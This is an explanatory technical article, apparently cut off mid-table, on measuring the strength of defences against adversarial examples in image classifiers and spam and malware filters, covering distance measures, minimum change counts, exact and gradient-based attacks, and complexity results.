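# Measuring the strength of adversarial defences when the attacker knows the whole system

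## What is being compared when the attacker knows the whole system?

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong or forbidden output. The change can be too slight for a person to notice. Researchers study these inputs partly for security, since spammers and malware authors gain from getting past a model. They also study them to see a model's worst-case behaviour, which tests on typical inputs seldom reveal.

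A defence is any step that a developer takes to make the alteration fail, such as training the model differently or putting a filter in front of it. Choosing between two defences requires a measure of strength. One candidate is the smallest number of input elements (pixels, words, tokens) that an attacker must change together to flip the output, where a larger number means a stronger defence. Rival measures use the size of the change, the share of inputs that withstand a change of fixed size, a mathematical proof, or the amount of computing the attacker needs. On any of these measures, the hardest test for a defence is an attacker who knows the model and the defence completely.

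Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took photographs that AlexNet, an image classifier of the time, labelled correctly, and added a faint pattern to each. They computed each pattern from the network itself, adjusting the picture until the label changed. AlexNet labelled every altered photograph shown in the paper as an ostrich. The patterns had to be magnified tenfold to be visible in print.

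The problem arose earlier in spam filtering. In 2004, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues pointed out in *Adversarial Classification* that spammers manipulate the data a filter receives. Suppose a filter gives each word a weight, positive for words common in spam and negative for words common in ordinary mail, and blocks a message when the total is too high. A spammer can misspell the words typical of spam, or add innocent ones until the total drops below the threshold. Unlike the ostrich patterns, these changes are visible to any reader, but the message still advertises the same product. So a "small" change can mean either one that people can't see or one that doesn't interfere with the attacker's purpose.

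Some defences change how a model is trained. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, mixed newly generated adversarial examples into the training data with their correct labels, a method now called adversarial training. Randomised smoothing is applied when the model is used. The system classifies many noisy copies of the input and returns the most common answer. Resistance to attack is not enough to make a defence useful, because a model that gives the same answer to every input resists every attempt to change its output. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, therefore ask evaluators to report accuracy on unaltered inputs as well.

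### What the attacker wants, knows and may change

A claim that a defence "works" is only definite if it comes with a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted changes. Carlini and colleagues regard the threat model as part of the defence itself, because without one no experiment could contradict the developer's claim. An attack must also stay within the threat model to disprove the claim. If a developer claims resistance to changes up to a stated size, an attack that succeeds with a larger change may be worth knowing about, but it does not disprove the claim.

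The attacker's goal may be any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). Malware authors want a detector to change its answer from "malicious" to "benign", and gain nothing when it flags a harmless program. The smallest change that produces any wrong label is the minimum over all the wrong labels, so it can never exceed the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. A defence tested only with targeted attacks will therefore look stronger than the same defence tested with untargeted ones.

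An attacker's knowledge is usually described at three levels. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the system and typically can only send inputs and see the outputs, which are sometimes confidence scores and sometimes just a label. A grey-box attacker is anywhere in between, and might know the architecture but not the weights (the numbers the model learned in training). Work on defences commonly uses a slightly narrower sense of white-box, in which the attacker knows the weights, the defence and its settings, but not necessarily the training data. This is enough for measurement because the weights and the defence determine which changes to an input will change the output, regardless of the training data. An attacker with this knowledge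 can also design an adaptive attack, which targets the particular defence under test.

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) describes a grey-box attacker who knows a classifier's type and which features it uses, but has neither its weights nor its training data. The attacker collects similar data, trains a substitute classifier, and attacks the substitute, hoping that the same attack will work on the original.

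The comparison also depends on which changes the attacker may make. Some limit is necessary, because an unrestricted attacker could replace the photograph with a real picture of an ostrich, and the model would be correct to label it an ostrich. The common limit is a budget, the largest change allowed in a stated unit. In spam filtering, Biggio and colleagues suggest capping the number of words the attacker may alter, so that the message keeps its meaning. Their PDF malware case is more awkward because the attacker cannot feasibly remove content from the file, and adding content may shift several features at once. A malicious program may even change a great deal, provided it still does its damage, and in that case the size of the change is a poor description of what limits the attacker.

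### Three distances on four numbers

A model receives an image as a list of numbers, one or more per pixel. Four numbers are enough to show how the standard distances differ. An invented classifier doubles the third number, subtracts the other three, and outputs "spam" if the resulting score is above zero. For the input (0.2, 0.4, 0.9, 0.2), the score is 1.8 − 0.8 = 1, so the output is "spam". To change the output, an attacker has to lower the score by 1, and there are several ways to do that.

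| Altered input | Elements changed (L0) | Straight-line length (L2) | Largest single change (L∞) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (0.34, 0.54, 0.61, 0.34) | 4 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| (0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.4) | 4 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

All three changes bring the score to zero (the middle row up to rounding) and flip the output. L0 distance is the number of elements that differ, regardless of the size of each difference. L2 distance is ordinary geometric length, the square root of the sum of the four squared differences. L∞ distance is the largest difference in any one element, regardless of how many others changed. Each row is the smallest possible change by one of these distances, but another row is smaller by a different distance. An attacker who can change only a few elements, but by a large amount, would choose the first row, and one who must keep every element close to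 its original value would choose the last.

The last row also shows how an image's label can change while the image looks the same. Goodfellow and colleagues worked this out for models that multiply each input number by a weight and add up the results. If an attacker moves each of $n$ elements by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that favours the wrong label, and the weights have average size $m$, the score shifts by $\varepsilon m n$. The L∞ distance stays at $\varepsilon$ however large $n$ becomes. In the toy case $mn$ is 5, so each element has to move by 0.2. With 100,000 elements, the same average weight and the same margin of 1, moving each element by 0.000008 would be enough. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough for the same reasoning to apply. They changed the answer of GoogLeNet, another image classifier, by moving each element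 by at most .007, which matches the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

None of the three distances matches human perception exactly. Carlini and Wagner (2016) used all three in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* and declined to say which was best.

### The smallest change, or the most damage

With a distance $d$ in hand, the attacker's problem takes one of two forms. Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for the original input, $y$ for its correct label and $x'$ for the altered input. The smallest-change form is

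$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \neq y,$$

and the fixed-budget form is

$$\max_{x'} \; L(f(x'), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x') \leq \varepsilon,$$

where the loss $L$ is a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct answer. For the toy classifier, the smallest-change form has the answers 1, 0.38 and 0.2 under the three distances. Under a fixed L∞ budget of 0.1, the attacker can push the score from 1 down to 0.5 and no further, so the label survives. A budget of 0.3 takes the score to −0.5, past the threshold with room to spare.

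Szegedy and colleagues posed the problem as finding the smallest change that causes a misclassification. Biggio and colleagues preferred a fixed budget because an input that barely crosses the decision threshold stops working as soon as the defender shifts that threshold slightly. A sensible attacker therefore uses the whole budget to make the classifier confidently wrong. The smallest change is also harder to compute because, as *AttackBench* (2024) explains, the attacker must find a valid adversarial example and then also shrink the change.

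The two forms are closely related. An attacker can flip an output within budget $\varepsilon$ exactly when the smallest change that flips it is no larger than $\varepsilon$. Suppose that five test inputs have smallest distances of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, where 0 means that the model gets the input wrong before anyone touches it. Robust accuracy, the share of inputs still classified correctly after the attack, is then 60% at a budget of 0.15 and 20% at a budget of 0.3. Plotting it against every budget gives the robustness curve,

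$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \text{the share of inputs whose smallest distance is greater than } \varepsilon.$$

*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) favours smallest-change attacks for evaluation because one run gives the accuracy at every budget. The accuracy at one budget can't be converted back into the smallest change each input needs. If accuracy is 60% at a budget of 0.15, the inputs still classified correctly might be misclassified at 0.16 or only at 0.5.

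Most measures of a defence come from either the smallest-change form or the fixed-budget form. The minimum change count is the smallest-change form with L0 as the distance, and an average or median smallest distance summarises that form's results over many inputs. Robust accuracy comes from the fixed-budget form, as does the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts or inputs on which an attack reaches its goal. The attacker's computation is an exception because it measures how much work the search takes rather than any property of the change it finds.

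### What a successful attack proves, and what a failed one does not

Nobody can directly measure the smallest distance for a realistic network, so evaluators work with bounds. Szegedy and colleagues already called computing it exactly a hard problem and used an approximation.

A successful attack gives an upper bound on the number of changes needed to flip the output. Other attacks can lower this bound but not raise it. Suppose an attacker on the toy classifier overlooks the third number and raises the other three by a third each. This flips the output and proves that three changes are enough, but it doesn't show that one would also be enough.

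A lower bound needs a certificate, a proof that no change within a stated budget flips the output on a given input. The toy classifier allows a one-line certificate: if no element moves by more than $\varepsilon$, the score cannot fall by more than $5\varepsilon$, so every change with $\varepsilon$ below 0.2 leaves the output alone. For real networks such proofs are far harder to get. They also cover only the inputs on which someone has carried them out, as Carlini and colleagues stress, and give no guarantee for the next input to arrive. The true value lies between the two:

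$$\text{certified distance} \;\leq\; \text{true smallest distance} \;\leq\; \text{distance found by an attack}.$$

A failed attack does not prove that a defence is robust. It may have failed because no adversarial example exists within the budget, or because the search was bad. An exhaustive search that found nothing would prove robustness within that budget, but it would be a certificate. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random cases, where a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault. Adversarial examples can be similarly rare and still be easy to find for someone who knows where to look. A defence can also cause gradient masking, which makes the signals that guide an attack towards a wrong answer useless without removing the adversarial examples.

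Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that high robust accuracy may reflect a strong defence or merely a weak attack. The error is always in the same direction, because incomplete attacks make distances look too long and robust accuracy too high.

Two defences are hard to compare because a known attack gives only an upper bound on the smallest change that defeats a defence. Suppose the best known attack on defence A changes 12 pixels of a picture and the best known attack on defence B changes 5. This doesn't show that A is stronger, because a later attack on A may need to change only 2. A certificate that no change of 5 or fewer pixels flips A's output would settle the comparison for that picture, because the lower bound for A would then be above the upper bound for B.

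### Why assume that the attacker knows the design

Real attackers often know much less than a white-box attacker does. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical kind and says the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test for the worst case. Security practice nevertheless starts by assuming that the attacker has full knowledge. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, named after the cryptographer who set it out in 1883, a system should stay secure even when its design is public, because designs leak and outsiders can reconstruct them. In machine learning, an outsider can also query a model, train a substitute on the answers, and use attacks developed on the substitute against the original. For this reason, Carlini and Wagner describe white-box access as both a conservative and a realistic assumption.

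The principle allows some secrets. Cryptographers, for example, publish their algorithms but hide their keys. Carlini and colleagues apply the same standard to models, letting a defender keep a value secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Random noise meets this standard if the defence draws it afresh for each input and the attacker knows its distribution. A fixed random vector added to every output fails because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

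Giving the attacker the full design also improves the measurement. For a model whose output depends only on its input, the smallest change that flips the output is the same whoever is attacking. The attacker's knowledge affects only how close a search can get to that minimum. Withholding the design therefore gives a looser upper bound, which makes the defence look stronger by an unknown amount.

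## What does it mean to count the changes an attacker needs?

The minimum change count is the smallest number of input elements that an attacker must alter to flip a model's output. It suits inputs made of separate pieces, such as the words of an email, where each word is either present or absent. If no permitted alteration flips the output, the count has no finite value, which makes it hard to average counts across inputs.

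An average over many inputs doesn't show how much the number of changes varies between them. If five emails each need four changes, the average is 4. It is also 4 if four of the emails need one change and the fifth needs 16. A spammer who can make at most three changes per email gets none of the first set through, but four of the second.

### Changes that work only together

Suppose that the smallest successful attack on an email changes four words. Then no attack that changes three or fewer words succeeds, whatever replacements the attacker chooses. The four changes are "coordinated" in the sense that they flip the output only when all of them are made together.

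Yang and Chen (2018), in *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, give an example with decision trees, models that classify an email through a series of threshold tests. Their invented spam email has a dollar-sign share of 0.2 and contains 100 capital letters. If the filter is a single tree, the spammer evades it by cutting the dollar-sign share to 0.05. If the filter takes a majority vote of three trees, that change flips only one vote, and the spammer must also cut the capitals to 64. Yang and Chen then use two trees and let an email through only if both output "not spam". The spammer then needs three changes, to the dollar signs, the exclamation marks and the string "000".

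The count rose from 1 to 2 to 3 because of how the filter combined its trees. But the strictest rule blocks a legitimate email whenever either tree mistakes it for spam, and a count taken only on spam doesn't measure those errors.

### What counts as one change

Yang and Chen count putting 36 of 100 capitals into lower case as one change, because the filter stores the number of capitals as one feature. The spammer who has to satisfy two trees also makes one change, cutting the exclamation-mark share by about a twentieth, from 0.4 to 0.378. Cutting the dollar signs by three quarters is one change too. An evaluator who counted edited characters would get very different numbers for the same three attacks. Images have a similar ambiguity, because a colour pixel usually consists of three numbers. Altering one pixel can count as one change or as three, so counts are comparable only if they use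 the same unit.

One partial remedy is to price the changes. Yang and Chen define the attacker's cost as

$$c(x, x') = \sum_{j} c_j \,[x_j \neq x'_j],$$

where the bracket is 1 if feature $j$ has changed and 0 if it hasn't, and $c_j$ is large for a feature that is hard to alter or that the attacker's profit depends on. With every $c_j$ equal to 1, the cost is the plain count. Biggio and colleagues likewise want the distance to reflect the attacker's effort. But somebody has to choose the prices from knowledge of the field, and two evaluators who choose differently can rank the same two defences in opposite orders.

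### From one email to a whole filter

Research on spam and malware detection arrived at the count through what it calls minimum-cost evasion. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, set out the problem, which is the smallest-change form with a cost $c$ in place of the distance. Write $x$ for the spammer's original email and $x^*$ for the cheapest version of it that gets through. When the features are yes/no answers, such as whether a certain word occurs, the usual cost is the Hamming distance, which is another name for the L0 distance. The hardness of evasion is the expected value of that cost over all malicious inputs,

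$$H = \mathbb{E}_{x \,\sim\, \text{malicious}}\big[\,c(x^*, x)\,\big].$$

For yes/no features, the measure is the minimum number of features a spammer has to modify, averaged over malicious inputs. Zhang and colleagues credit it to earlier work on combined classifiers, which used it to show that averaging several linear filters can make evasion harder. Leaving out legitimate emails makes sense for spam because hardly anyone wants their legitimate email to be classified as spam. With an image classifier, an attacker might want to have any class mistaken for another, so the average has to cover every class.

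Two invented spam filters show how the measure behaves. Each checks for six suspicious words, adds up the weights of the words it finds, and blocks the email if the total is at least 4.5. The first filter gives the words weights of 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The second gives each word 10/6, or about 1.67, so that both sets of weights add up to 10. All the weights are positive, so the spammer can lower the total only by removing words.

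| Suspicious words in the email | First filter: score | First filter: removals needed | Second filter: score | Second filter: removals needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 10 | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| The first three | 7 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| The last five | 5 | 1 | 8.33 | 3 |
| Average | | 1.33 | | 2.67 |

When the first filter scores the email with all six words, removing the heavy word leaves a score of 5, which is still blocked, and removing one more word lowers it to 4, which gets through. Removing all five light words also leaves 5, so every successful attack must remove the heavy word. The second filter still blocks the email after any three removals, which leave a score of 5, but lets it through after any four, which leave 3.33. On these three emails, the second filter's hardness of evasion is twice that of the first.

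The minimum is easy to find here because the spammer can remove the heaviest words first. A bad order can lead to a much larger number that still looks like a minimum. If the first filter's threshold is raised to 5.5, removing the heavy word alone is enough. A spammer who starts with the light words has to remove all five, and putting any one back gets the email blocked again. Every change in that attack is necessary, but the attack makes five changes when one would be enough. An evaluator therefore can't establish the minimum by checking that every change in an attack is necessary.

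Real spammers may well deliberately make more changes than the minimum. Biggio and colleagues' attack has an optional term that pulls the altered input towards typical legitimate ones. With this term, the attacker may have to make more modifications to reach the same score, but is less likely to get stuck at an input that the classifier still detects. They describe this as a trade-off between the chance of evading and the number of modifications. The minimum change count covers only the end of this trade-off with the fewest modifications.

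### Weight evenness

The second filter does better because no single word carries much of its score. Zhang and colleagues describe a measure, proposed later than hardness of evasion, that captures this directly. Sort the absolute values of a linear filter's $d$ weights from largest to smallest and write them $|w_{(1)}| \geq |w_{(2)}| \geq \dots \geq |w_{(d)}|$. The weight evenness is

$$E = \frac{2}{d-1}\left[\, d - \sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} |w_{(i)}|}{\sum_{j=1}^{d} |w_{(j)}|} \,\right].$$

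The fraction is the share of the total weight held by the $k$ heaviest features. For the first filter, these shares are 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, which sum to 4.5, so $E = \tfrac{2}{5}(6 - 4.5) = 0.6$. For the second filter, they are 1/6, 2/6 and so on up to 1, which sum to 3.5, so $E = \tfrac{2}{5}(6 - 3.5) = 1$. A filter that put all its weight on one word would score 0.

Weight evenness is very cheap to compute. It needs no attack and no emails, only the weights. But it is a stand-in for the count, and it can get the order wrong, because the threshold appears nowhere in the formula. Consider a third filter with weights 4, 4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. Its evenness is 0.44, worse than the first filter's 0.6. Now set the threshold of both at 5.5 and send them the email with all six words. The first filter fails after one removal, as before. The third still has a score of 6 after losing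 one of its heavy words, so the spammer has to remove two. The less even filter is harder to evade. (A perfectly even filter does at least as well as any other on this email, given the same total weight and threshold. The trouble arises between filters that are uneven in different ways.)

The formula also applies only to linear models. In a neural network, the effect of one input element depends on the others, so there is no single weight per element to sort.

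### More features, larger counts

Designers often discard features to make a filter faster. This may not reduce accuracy on ordinary email, but Zhang and colleagues were concerned that it reduces security. If the second filter keeps only three of its words and gives each a weight of 10/3, the email with all six words still scores 10, but the spammer now needs to remove only two words instead of four. The weight evenness is 1 both before and after the change.

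Their proposal is to build the count into the choice of features. For a candidate set of features $\theta$, they maximise

$$G(\theta) + \lambda\, S(\theta),$$

where $G$ estimates accuracy without any attack, $S$ is the hardness of evasion, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the designer will trade for security. The search adds or removes one feature at a time. It also has to simulate attacks to estimate $S$, because Zhang and colleagues knew of no technique that could estimate it otherwise.

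They caution that the value of $S$ may depend on how many features there are, which matters when comparing defences. An even filter with sixty words, a total weight of 10 and the same threshold of 4.5 would need 34 removals from an email containing all sixty. Whether that makes it much stronger than the six-word filter depends on what the features are. A spammer with 34 words to remove has more rewriting to do. But if a camera has ten times as many pixels, an attacker who sticks a patch on a road sign changes ten times as many of them with no extra work.

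To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues suggest dividing $\lambda$ by the largest count found among the malicious inputs. This is reasonable for balancing accuracy against security when choosing features. But it would make the count useless as a measure of strength, because a filter on which every spam email needs 4 changes and a filter on which every spam email needs 34 would both score 1.

Yang and Chen found a similar dependence on few features in random forests, which combine many decision trees. They trained 100 trees on a public spam dataset with 57 features. Nine features appeared in at least 80% of the trees, and 22 appeared in at least half, so changing one feature could affect most of the forest. Their method builds trees that are less likely to use a feature if changing it would often turn a "spam" answer into "not spam". At each branching point, they estimate this by multiplying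 the difference in the proportion of spam between the two branches by the share of the training data that reaches that point. The method also picks a random subset of the trees for each classification. They report that it was more robust than an ordinary random forest on spam and intrusion-detection data.

### Cohen's proposal

Bram Cohen's post *More on Adversary Resistant Neural Networks* proposes changing a neural network's wiring to spread its reliance more widely, so that an attacker would need to control about 10 bits instead of 2. Cohen had earlier hoped for a number that would grow in proportion to $N$, presumably the size of the input, but settled on 10 as more likely to succeed. He doesn't define a "bit". If it means an input element, the target is a minimum change count of about 10. He gives no measurement to support the starting figure of 2. The post plans an experiment but reports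 no results, and nobody appears to have published a test of the idea.

Cohen's reason for changing the structure is probably his view, argued in *AI thoughts*, that what makes deep networks trainable also makes them open to attack. Training works by tracing how a small change inside the network affects the output, and an attacker can trace the effect of a change to the input in the same way.

The simpler of his two designs divides the inputs into three buckets. Each bucket gets a third of each layer, and the designer sets every connection between buckets to zero, which leaves three small networks side by side. The final output is the sum of one value from each network. Cohen expects this to reduce accuracy a good deal. Suppose a spam filter should check whether the sender's name matches the sender's address. If the name is in one bucket and the address in another, no small network receives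 both, and the sum of a score for the name and a score for the address cannot express whether they match.

The second design is meant to recover the accuracy. It has six buckets and two phases:

- The first phase has 15 small networks, one for each way of picking two buckets out of six. One of them receives buckets 1 and 2, another receives buckets 1 and 3, and so on.
- The second phase also has 15 small networks. Each takes the results of three first-phase networks that between them cover all six buckets exactly once, such as 1–2 with 3–4 and 5–6.

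The final layer takes one value from each second-phase network, with a weight of 1. Now some first-phase network receives both the name and the address, and every second-phase network depends on the whole input. (Cohen also writes that every first-phase group meets every other exactly once in the second phase, but this holds only for groups with no bucket in common.) Cohen notes that the design could fail if the first phase just copies its inputs forward and leaves all the useful computation to the second, because the wiring would then make no difference. To prevent this, he suggests zeroing out many of the values passed between the phases, making the second phase shallow, or both. He hopes the result will resist attack without a big loss of accuracy and make fewer accidental errors.

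### Adding the outputs or letting them vote

A linear filter is already a sum of separate parts. Cohen calls it obvious that the three-bucket design increases resistance, but it isn't obvious for this kind of filter. If we split the words of the first filter above into three buckets of two, the bucket scores for the full email are 6, 2 and 2. These still add up to 10, and two removals still evade the filter. Any benefit from the separation must therefore come from its effect on non-linear networks.

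Even there, one network can outweigh the others in a plain sum. Suppose the three small networks each give a score of 2, and a positive total means "spam". If an attacker alters only the first bucket and lowers the first network's score to −5, the total becomes −1 and the email goes through, even though the other two networks were right. If changing a single element can push one network that far, the minimum change count of the whole system is 1. Cohen puts no limit on the size of each output, so the design doesn't rule this out.

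A majority vote fixes this problem. Each network outputs only "spam" or "not spam", so a score of −5 counts the same as a score of −0.1. An attacker confined to one bucket can flip only one vote, so if all three networks were right to begin with, the attacker needs at least one change in each of two buckets. Capping the scores is a weaker fix. With a cap of 1 in either direction, the example becomes 1 + 1 − 1 and the email stays blocked, but if the two untouched networks had scores of only 0.3, the total would be −0.4 and the email would get through. However, voting discards how confident each network is, so two networks that barely lean one way will outvote a third with strong evidence for the other.

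Voting does not make the six-bucket design safe against an attacker who alters only one bucket. An altered element in bucket 1 enters five of the first-phase networks, each of which feeds three second-phase networks, so it can affect all fifteen final values. The remaining protection depends on the five networks reacting differently to the same alteration. If a majority of the fifteen final values decided the output, and all began correct, an attacker confined to bucket 1 would have to make eight of them wrong, which requires affecting at least three of the five first-phase networks. Cohen relies on the paths being different enough that the values will not change together. That may be too optimistic, because an alteration developed on a substitute model can also cause errors in the original. A small first experiment would be to train the six-bucket network, alter one bucket at a time, and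 record how many of the fifteen values change together.

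## How is the smallest number of changes found or bounded?

An evaluator can compute the smallest number of changes exactly for a few simple kinds of model, but can only find upper and lower bounds for neural networks of realistic size.

### Sorting the weights of a linear filter

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) proved in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* that taking the heaviest words first, as with the spam filters above, works for any linear model with yes/no features. If some weights are negative, the spammer may also add words, since adding a word of weight −2 lowers the score as much as removing a word of weight 2. The spammer makes the changes in order, largest fall first, until the email gets through. This gives the smallest number of changes because no set of $k$ changes can lower the score by more than the $k$ largest falls.

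Sorting only works if every change takes the same effort. Suppose the spammer must lower the score by 3, and one available change lowers it by 2 for 1 unit of effort while another lowers it by 3 for 1.8 units. A spammer who starts with the largest reduction per unit of effort ends up making both changes, for 2.8 units, although the second alone would have been enough. When effort varies between changes, the task becomes a form of the knapsack problem, for which no known method is fast in every case.

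The smallest number of changes is also easy to find for a single decision tree with yes/no features. The evaluator counts the features that would have to change for the input to reach each endpoint that gives the other answer, and keeps the smallest count.

### Integer programming for many trees

Boosted trees resemble a random forest, except that each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. In either kind of model, an evaluator can't treat the trees one at a time, because a single change may move the input to a new endpoint in dozens of them. One tree's best endpoint may also require a feature to be below 1 while another's requires it to be above 2. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, gave the whole problem to an integer-programming solver, which minimises a sum under linear constraints when some variables must be 0 or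 1.

Their worked example has one tree, two features and the input $(x_0, x_1) = (0, 3)$. The tree has four possible outputs:

- −2 if $x_0$ is below 1
- 1 if $x_0$ is at least 1 but below 2
- −1 if $x_0$ is at least 2 and $x_1$ is below 1
- 2 if $x_0$ is at least 2 and $x_1$ is at least 1

The class depends on whether the output is negative, so the attacker has to raise it from −2 to at least 0. Let $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ be 1 when $x_0 < 2$, $x_0 < 1$ and $x_1 < 1$ respectively, and let $l_1$ to $l_4$ mark which of the four outputs the tree gives. The program is

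$$
\begin{aligned}
\min \;\; & 1 - p_1 + p_2 \\
\text{subject to} \;\; & p_1 \leq p_0 \\
& l_1 + l_2 + l_3 + l_4 = 1, \quad l_1 + l_2 = p_0 \\
& l_1 \leq p_1 \leq 1 - l_2, \quad l_3 \leq p_2 \leq 1 - l_4 \\
& -2l_1 + l_2 - l_3 + 2l_4 \geq 0.
\end{aligned}
$$

The original input has $p_1 = 1$ and $p_2 = 0$, so the quantity to minimise starts at 0. It rises by 1 if $x_0$ moves to 1 or above, and by 1 if $x_1$ moves below 1, so it counts the changes. The constraint $p_1 \leq p_0$ rules out a number that is below 1 but not below 2. The two middle lines make the output agree with the tests, and the last line requires the class to flip. Setting $x_0$ to 1.5 gives an output of 1 with one change. No solution with a count of 0 satisfies the last line, so the minimum is 1.

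For a real ensemble, the program has the same form but is longer. Trees that contain the same test share one variable, and the last constraint adds up the outputs of all the trees. The solver tries values for the 0/1 variables and abandons a branch of the search once it can prove that no attack in it beats the best found so far. If it finishes, it returns an attack and a proof that no attack needs fewer changes.

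Kantchelian and colleagues applied this to telling 2s from 6s in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits stored as 784 greyscale pixels each. They compared seven models on 100 images that all seven classified correctly. The random forest and the boosted trees had error rates of 0.25% or less, compared with 1.5% for the two linear models, but were the easiest to evade under every distance measure. One linear model was more fragile than the other because its training had concentrated the weight on fewer pixels. Weight evenness is meant to detect this weakness.

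A support vector machine, which classifies an input by its similarity to stored training examples, appeared to be the hardest to evade. But for that model and the neural network, Kantchelian and colleagues used a search that changed one pixel at a time instead of the solver, so the counts for both are upper bounds. Comparing these bounds with exact counts for other models makes both look harder to evade than they may be.

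Kantchelian and colleagues then tried to make boosted trees harder to evade. In each of 1,000 training rounds, they used a fast greedy attack to alter up to 28 pixels of every training image, then trained the next tree on both the originals and the altered copies. The new ensemble was as accurate as the old one, and evading it required changing more pixels than evading the support vector machine did, though smaller L2 and L∞ changes were now enough to evade it. The solver had not finished searching for an optimal attack on the new ensemble after a day on a six-core computer. The pixel counts reported for this ensemble are therefore upper bounds too, the smallest the solver found within an hour.

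### Why nobody can solve large networks exactly

An attacker can pick ten pixels out of 784 in about $2 \times 10^{22}$ ways, even before choosing new values for them. Sorting avoids most of that work for linear models, but there is strong reason to think that no method does so for every neural network. Barceló and colleagues proved that finding the smallest number of changes is NP-complete for networks of ReLU units, which pass on a positive number and replace a negative one with 0. Anyone can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but no known method finds one in a manageable time for every large case. Kantchelian and colleagues proved the same for tree ensembles.

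The proof for networks relies on a known NP-complete problem. A museum wants to post as few guards as possible at the junctions of its corridors so that every corridor has a guard at one end or the other. The proof builds a network with one input per junction, which is 1 if the junction has a guard and 0 if not. All inputs start at 0. For each corridor, the network has a unit that outputs $\max(0, 1 - u - v)$, where $u$ and $v$ are the inputs for its two ends. This output is 1 if the corridor is unguarded and 0 otherwise. The network's answer flips only when all these units output 0. The smallest number of input changes that flips the answer is therefore the smallest number of guards, so a fast method for every network would also solve the museum problem quickly.

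Proving that no attack exists is hard in another way, because no known kind of proof is always short. Anyone can check a successful attack by running the altered input through the model. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) shows that for ReLU networks, finding an attack within a budget is NP-complete and proving that none exists is coNP-complete. Choosing weights that make a network robust on even one input belongs to a class that computer scientists believe is harder than both. It would probably stay hard even with a machine that solved NP-complete problems instantly, because the developer needs one set of weights that works against all alterations. Marro and Lombardi suggest that this is why attackers have broken so many defences. Their theorems cover L2, L∞ and related distances, but not the number of changes. For that measure, Barceló and colleagues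 found the same difference between attacking and certifying, at least when the inputs are yes/no.

These are worst-case results, and trained networks may be much easier than ones built to encode puzzles. Marro and Lombardi ran seven ordinary attack methods and an exact solver on small networks of about 2,000 to 80,000 weights. The smallest change the attacks found for each image was on average 4.09% larger in L∞ distance than the true minimum for MNIST, and 2.21% larger for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. This suggests that attacks can give close upper bounds. But the experiment took about 45,000 core-hours, and the averages exclude the 12% of MNIST images and 16% of CIFAR-10 images on which the solver didn't reach an optimum. The attacks may well have done worst on those images.

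### Upper bounds from gradient attacks

A gradient attack computes how the model's loss responds to a slight change in each input element, moves the elements a little in the most damaging direction, and repeats. To keep the change small as well, the attack needs a distance that varies gradually as the elements move, as L2 distance does. The number of changed pixels rises from 0 to 1 when one pixel moves by 0.001, and is still 1 if that pixel moves by 0.5. Because this count is flat apart from the jump, the attack can't use its slope to find which changes are almost unnecessary.

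Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2025), in *σ-zero*, replaced the count with a smooth approximation. If $\delta_i$ is the change to element $i$, they use

$$\hat{\ell}_0(\delta) = \sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma}, \qquad \sigma = 0.001.$$

A change of 0.5 adds 0.996 to the sum $\hat{\ell}_0$, a change of 0.01 adds 0.09, and an untouched element adds nothing. The attack minimises $L + \hat{\ell}_0/d$, where $d$ is the number of elements. The loss $L$ is 0 once the model is wrong and at least 1 until then, while $\hat{\ell}_0/d$ never exceeds 1. Fooling the model therefore always takes priority over making fewer changes, and nobody has to tune a weight between the two terms.

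Each of the 1,000 steps runs as follows:

- Compute the gradient and scale it so that its largest entry is 1.
- Move the altered input one step, keeping every element within its valid range.
- Undo every change smaller than a cut-off, which starts at 0.3.
- Raise the cut-off slightly if the model's answer is wrong, and lower it slightly if the answer is right.
- Save the altered input if it fools the model with fewer changes than any before it.

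The cut-off is essential because the smooth count shrinks changes without making them exactly zero. When Cinà and colleagues used the smooth count alone, the attack changed nearly all of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. The full method changed a median of 32 values on the same model.

They compared σ-zero with earlier attacks on networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. FMN, from *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, was among the fastest. The most accurate earlier attack was a version of Brendel and Bethge's attack that starts from an image the model already misclassifies and works back towards the original. Each cell below gives the median number of changes, the share of images fooled within 24 changes, and the seconds per image.

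| Network | FMN | Brendel and Bethge | σ-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, M1 | 29; 36%; 0.21 s | 19; 67%; 0.77 s | 16; 84%; 0.31 s |
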